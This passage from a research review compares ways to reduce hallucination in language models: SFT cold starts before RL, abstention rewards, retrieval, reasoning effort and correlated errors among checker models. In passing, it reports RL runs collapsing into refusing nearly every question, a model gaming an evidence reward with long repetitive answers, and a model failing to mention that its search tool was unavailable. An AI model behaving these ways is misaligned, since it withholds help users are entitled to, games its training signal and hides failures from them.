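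Random SFT greatly raised abstention recall, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model almost never abstained. But a model that always abstains would score 100% on this measure. On the medical questions, random SFT made the answers no more reliable than RL alone did, so the model abstained more often without getting better at choosing when. In mathematics, both cold starts made the answers less reliable than RL alone did. The mathematics rows use different abstention rewards, each test had only about 100 questions, and there is no result for SFT alone, so how SFT and RL interact is unknown.

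A cold start may still keep a model from abstaining on most questions. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions after RL alone, 73% after random SFT and RL, and 7% after R-Tuning and RL. In mathematics, however, the R-Tuned model abstained 96% of the time at the same reward.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced KnowRL, which combines a cold start with GRPO, and also found that the cold start prevented collapse into refusals in only some runs. KnowRL gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Every run without the cold start collapsed, as did every run at the learning rate in the published code, even with the cold start. With a cold start and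 a different learning rate, refusals were at 0.2% near the end of training.

Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with KnowRL and four other factuality methods, all of which apply SFT and then RL or preference tuning. The second stage barely changed the SFT model. With two exceptions on long answers, no method significantly beat the original model on any of four benchmarks. They trained only small LoRA adapters and gave one RL method a tenth of its published training, so full-scale runs might do better. Even so, the results suggest that training in both stages may not make a model more factual.

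In search systems, the two stages affect abstention differently. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found that the refusal rate stayed between 11% and 13% whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the supervised fine-tuning examples. With reinforcement learning from scratch, increasing the share of unanswerable questions from 10% to 20% raised the refusal rate from 6% to 29% and cut accuracy from 48% to 43%.

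### CTRL-RAG: easy examples first, harder questions later

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, trained models to answer from retrieved documents, using SFT as a cold start before RL. They sorted questions by how many of eight attempts succeeded. SFT used about 74,000 examples, four-fifths of them from questions where all eight attempts succeeded. RL used mostly questions with both successes and failures, which give GRPO a training signal.

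Their reward measures how much an answer depends on its evidence:

[log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except d)] / √T

Here d is the supporting document whose removal makes the answer least likely, and T is the answer's length in tokens. If removing d lowers the log-probability of a 100-token answer by 20, the reward is 2. Differences below a threshold count as zero. Without the division by √T, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers. Since an answer can depend on its documents and still be wrong, a hybrid version keeps the rescaled reward for right answers and sets it to zero for wrong ones.

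The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Every RL run starts from the SFT model in the same row.

| Model | SFT | RL: correctness | RL: correctness and citations | RL: evidence | RL: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 72.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 80.3 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
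| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning with every reward, and the hybrid reward added 3.4 to 8.4 points. More than half of the largest gain comes from one biomedical benchmark, where the smaller model's score rose from 43.0 to 74.8. In one training run, accuracy without documents hardly changed, while the benefit of providing documents grew by 6 points, so the model learned to use documents better rather than to recall more facts.

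The ablations compare versions of the reward. For the larger model without reasoning, multiplying the evidence reward by correctness gave 83.7 on the six ordinary benchmarks and 79.3 on PRGB, which tests faithfulness to the documents. Adding the two rewards instead gave 82.7 and 80.0. Tan and colleagues never ran RL without the SFT cold start, so their results show that RL helps after it but not whether it was necessary.

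### Do objectives conflict less under RL?

A developer may want a model to recall facts, follow its sources and abstain, but training for one goal can undo progress towards another. Ren, Lu and colleagues (*Enough is as good as a feast*, 2026) studied whether such conflicts depend on the kind of training. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, code, instruction-following, logic puzzles and ranking, using either SFT or GRPO. They then merged pairs of copies by combining their weights and measured how much of each skill remained.

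When merged with TIES, a method that reduces clashes between weight changes, the SFT models lost 19% of their average score and the GRPO models lost 7.1%. Instruction-following scores fell by 25% after SFT but did not fall after GRPO. The gap in average score was smaller with simple weight averaging, where the SFT models lost 22% and the GRPO models lost 17%. Scores on logic puzzles fell under both kinds of training.

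Ren and colleagues give three reasons. First, RL also learns from wrong answers, which they argue makes its updates less biased. Second, its updates shrink as the model improves. With a right-or-wrong reward, the average size of GRPO's advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of being right. This falls from 1 when the model is right half the time to 0.2 when it is right 99% of the time. Third, RL trains on the model's own answers, which need smaller changes to the weights. In mathematics, the weights changed by 6.5 after SFT, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 after RL. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from whose answers the model learns from, so a cold start built from the model's own answers might cause less conflict than one copied from a stronger model.

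None of the five tasks tests factual recall, and merging separate models is not the same as training one model in stages. A model can also lose factual recall when its weights change little. Yao and colleagues found that DeepMath-Zero's weights changed about 80 times less than those of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but it lost 20 points on TriviaQA, compared with 6 for the distilled model.

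## Do systems that intervene at every stage beat the best single intervention?

Most current chatbots combine several interventions. Developers train the model for factuality, let it reason before it answers, and give it web search. Removing one of these interventions usually lowers the system's factuality score. But few developers have published scores for each intervention alone, so it is often unclear whether the whole system beats the best single one.

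### What removing one part measures

An ablation removes one part from a full system and measures how far the score falls. With two interventions, the loss from removing A is

s_AB − s_B = (s_A − s₀) + interaction

The loss is therefore the gain from A alone plus the interaction. In the earlier invented example, with scores of 60, 70, 68 and 74, removing A lowers the score by 6 points, although adding A alone raises it by 10. With three interventions, the loss also includes A's interaction with C and the three-way interaction. Removing each of the three in turn requires four versions of the system, including the full one, while testing every combination requires eight.

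*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports a typical ablation. Its models answer questions about satellite and aerial images after SFT and after RL guided by a hallucination detector. They also use self-reflection, correcting their answers in response to diagnostic feedback.

| Average score on four benchmarks | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
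| Full system | 58.93 | 70.53 |
| Without RL | 56.39 | 67.69 |
| Without self-reflection | 55.41 | 62.99 |

RL adds 2.5 to 2.8 points to a model that already has SFT and self-reflection. The ablation did not include SFT alone, so RL might add much more or much less without self-reflection.

Some ablations remove only a component of one stage. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) combines retrieval, SFT and RL. Dropping the hallucination critic from the RL reward lowered the average overlap with the reference answers by 2.59 points. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines retrieved documents, an instruction to abstain when unsure, and RL. Its ablations likewise examine the two components of the reward. Such results help with designing a reward, but they don't show whether a developer needs all three stages.

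### Eight versions of one chemistry model

Liu, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination*, tested every combination of three training stages for OmniChem, a 7-billion-parameter chemistry model. The first stage is further pretraining on chemistry articles and books. The second is SFT on synthetic questions, answers and reasoning. In the third, adaptive training, a judge model scores OmniChem as it trains, and a program uses the scores to adjust settings such as the learning rate. For versions without the synthetic examples, the researchers substituted the same amount of ordinary chemistry questions and answers.

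Their hallucination test, ChemJudge, has 471 questions. Each answer starts with ten points and loses one for every hallucination, or all ten if the answer is irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of points lost, so lower is better. ChemBench is an independent chemistry benchmark on which higher is better. A dash marks a missing score.

| Training stages | ChemJudge, points lost | ChemBench |
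|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 21.68% | 46.47 |
| Chemistry pretraining | 30.17% | – |
| Synthetic examples | 19.26% | 39.08 |
| Adaptive training | 57.09% | – |
| Pretraining and synthetic examples | 24.31% | – |
| Pretraining and adaptive training | 32.48% | 42.14 |
| Synthetic examples and adaptive training | 31.30% | 38.15 |
| All three | 4.71% | 49.82 |

All three stages together did far better than any one alone, but the ablations greatly overstate each stage's contribution. Removing any one stage from the full model lowered its score by 20 to 28 points. These drops add up to 74 points, but the full model scored only 17 points higher than the version with none of the stages. The synthetic examples alone raised the score by 2.4 points, while chemistry pretraining and adaptive training each lowered it when used alone.

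Every pair of stages also did worse than no stages. A developer who added one stage at a time and kept only improvements would have stopped after adding the synthetic examples, at 19.26%, and never found the best version.

The stages seem to depend on each other mainly because each can cause damage that another repairs. Liu and colleagues report that some versions of the model repeated themselves or forgot earlier skills. The version with pretraining and synthetic examples scored 2.56% on a multiple-choice test, well below random guessing, so it must usually have failed to answer in the required form. Since an irrelevant answer loses all ten points on ChemJudge, some of the highest "hallucination" figures probably come from models that had stopped working properly.

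On ChemBench, the full model was only 3.4 points better than the version with none of the stages. ChemBench is a better guide to the general benefit than ChemJudge, because adaptive training used ChemJudge's scoring method as feedback, though with a different judge model. On a test where about half the questions had no correct option, the full model scored 62.1 and the version without synthetic examples scored 63.4.

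### The credit depends on the order

Other researchers build a system one part at a time. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, for a competition in which models answered questions about photographs. Their RL used the three-valued reward (+1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong). The curriculum began with questions GPT-4.1 could answer and gradually added harder ones.

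| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.7% | 71.8% | 8.5% | −52.0 |
| SFT | 26.2% | 50.1% | 23.7% | −23.8 |
| SFT, RL | 5.9% | 3.2% | 90.9% | +2.7 |
| SFT, RL, curriculum | 19.0% | 9.7% | 71.3% | +9.3 |
| SFT, RL, curriculum, retrieval | 28.2% | 13.1% | 58.7% | +15.1 |

The full system has the best net score, but the table can't show how much each part contributed, because RL and retrieval appear only on top of earlier steps. Retrieval added 5.8 points as the last step and might have added more or less as the first. In the TruthRL experiments, retrieval added more to Llama's net score after RL than before it, but less to Qwen's.

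The net score also makes caution look better than it is. A program that always abstained would score zero, which is higher than SFT alone and nearly as high as SFT with RL. Retrieval's gain is more useful than its size suggests, because retrieval let the model answer more questions, raising right answers by 9.2 points and wrong ones by 3.4. But the test had only about 580 questions, so the net gain of 5.8 points could still be due to chance.

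Zhang and colleagues also tried image search, but they dropped it because it returned so many irrelevant results that the model sometimes did better without it.

### Search and reasoning in finished products

OpenAI ran gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, with search on and off to test the effect of adding one intervention to all the model's training. The figures come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. LongFact contains requests for long factual answers about concepts or objects, and FActScore contains requests for biographies.

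| gpt-5-thinking, hallucination rate | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed between a third and three-quarters of the remaining errors. The absolute gains were small because the trained model made few errors on these well-documented topics.

Comparisons of reasoning often isolate its effect less well. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that, on ordinary ChatGPT requests with search available, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6% of gpt-5-main's. But these are different models, which OpenAI describes as successors to o3 and GPT-4o respectively, and their training may account for much of the gap.

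In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested both reasoning and search on much harder questions. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model then asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge finds the cited source, reads the full text where possible, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains one invented package, function or argument.

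| Hallucination rate | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, neither | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

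For GPT-5.2, reasoning lowered the average rate by 5 points, and adding search lowered it by another 15.6. There is no result for search alone, so it is unclear whether the two together beat search alone or how they interact. Search slightly raised the rate for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Opus 4.5 on programming.

These rates measure grounding more than truth. A true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to recall both the source and its contents, so part of the benefit of search is better citations. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%, partly because many papers were PDFs that the model couldn't open.

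Early errors can also persist despite later interventions. Except in programming, hallucination rates tended to rise over the conversation, and models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models built on their own earlier mistakes, which remained in the prompt.

AA-Omniscience instead tests recall without search. Artificial Analysis reports these results on the current version, from October 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2 at its three highest reasoning-effort settings. The wrong-answer column is calculated from the other two.

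| Claude Fable 5.2 | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 13% | 64 |
| Extra high | 78% | 13% | 65 |
| Maximum | 79% | 12% | 67 |

More reasoning improves results only slightly at this level. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 4%, but lower net scores than Fable 5.2. That rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so a model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on only 1.6% of all questions. The 4% rate can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 30.2%, which is mostly the share of claims that failed a citation check.

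Developers' reports on newer models cover training in more detail than combinations of interventions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. One explanation is that better training and longer reasoning correct some of the same mistakes. In another test, the model needed search but the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention this, so training also affects how a model responds when another part of the system fails.

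Newer training does not always improve recall. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions without documents, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools help Google's models. However, Google's benchmark uses separate questions for recall and search, so the difference between those two scores also depends on which set is harder.

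### When two checks miss the same errors

A second intervention can remove only the errors that the first one leaves. Suppose two checks each catch 60% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, and the system withholds any answer that either check rejects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the wrong answers, so together they catch 84%. They also reject 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the right answers. If both make exactly the same mistakes, adding the second check leaves the figures at 60% and 5%.

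Even the independent checks have a strongly negative interaction, since simple addition would predict that they catch 120% of the errors. For cases between the two extremes, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each check misses an error, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The researchers had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and the correlation for their written verdicts was about 0.25. The table uses this value for the two invented checks, assuming that mistaken rejections have the same correlation and that 20% of answers are wrong before checking.

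| Overlap between the checks' mistakes | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Wrong, of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 84% | 9.75% | 4.2% |
| Partial (ρ = 0.25) | 78% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Complete (ρ = 1) | 60% | 5% | 9.5% |

With a correlation of this size, a second check keeps most of its value. Using a checker from another model family, a common way to reduce the overlap, seems to help little. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The second checker's accuracy probably matters more than its model family.

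Errors that models share are hard to find because agreement looks like confirmation. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no answer key and presents each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false statement.

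In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On a multiple-choice leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from tempting options or mistakes in the answer key. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them, so overlap may grow as models improve.

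Adding many more checkers therefore brings diminishing returns. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

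Choosing the best of several models' answers has a similar limit, because it can't help on a question they all get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, so no way of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, so this limit didn't apply.

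All these measurements compare different models. Two interventions on the same model may have more errors in common because they share its weights, unless one of them brings in outside information, as retrieval does.

### What would the same budget buy?

A full system also costs more than one of its parts, but the costs arise at different times.

| Intervention | Cost in advance | Cost for each answer |
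|---|---|---|
| SFT, preference tuning or RL | Data and training | None, unless answers become longer |
| Prompt optimization | Trial runs | A longer prompt |
| Retrieval or web search | An index, if the system has its own | Searches and a longer prompt |
| Reasoning | Usually training | Extra tokens |
| DoLa | Almost none | A small slowdown |
| Consistency check | None | A second answer and a comparison |

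Chuang and colleagues reported a slowdown of 1–8% for DoLa, while Sakai and colleagues later measured about 24%. Checking every claim against the web is much more expensive. In tests by Fan and colleagues, the searches for ten long responses cost about 11 cents, not counting the judge model. At that rate, the searches for a million responses would cost $11,000. Training a model to avoid the same errors might be cheaper at that volume, but checking would probably be cheaper for a system that answers a few thousand questions.

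A fair test of a combination would give its best single part the same total budget. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this for their full systems, though Liu and colleagues did keep the amount of fine-tuning data equal. Some two-stage experiments come closer. In *Abstain-R1*, a longer SFT run with as many steps as the RL made the model refuse more unanswerable questions, but SFT followed by RL answered more of the answerable ones correctly. In the BetterTogether experiments on HotpotQA, a second round of prompt optimization didn't help, but adding fine-tuning improved two of the three models.

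More reasoning can reduce hallucination more than adding search does. On the legal questions in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.2 without search hallucinated in 25.7% of its claims at high reasoning effort, compared with 35.6% with search at the default effort. Without search, Opus 4.5's rate barely changed with more reasoning (46.2% at low effort and 44.8% at high), but search lowered it to 33.0%. These comparisons don't hold computation equal, because the number of tokens and searches differs between settings. They suggest that the best use of extra computation depends on the model, so a developer would have to test both options.
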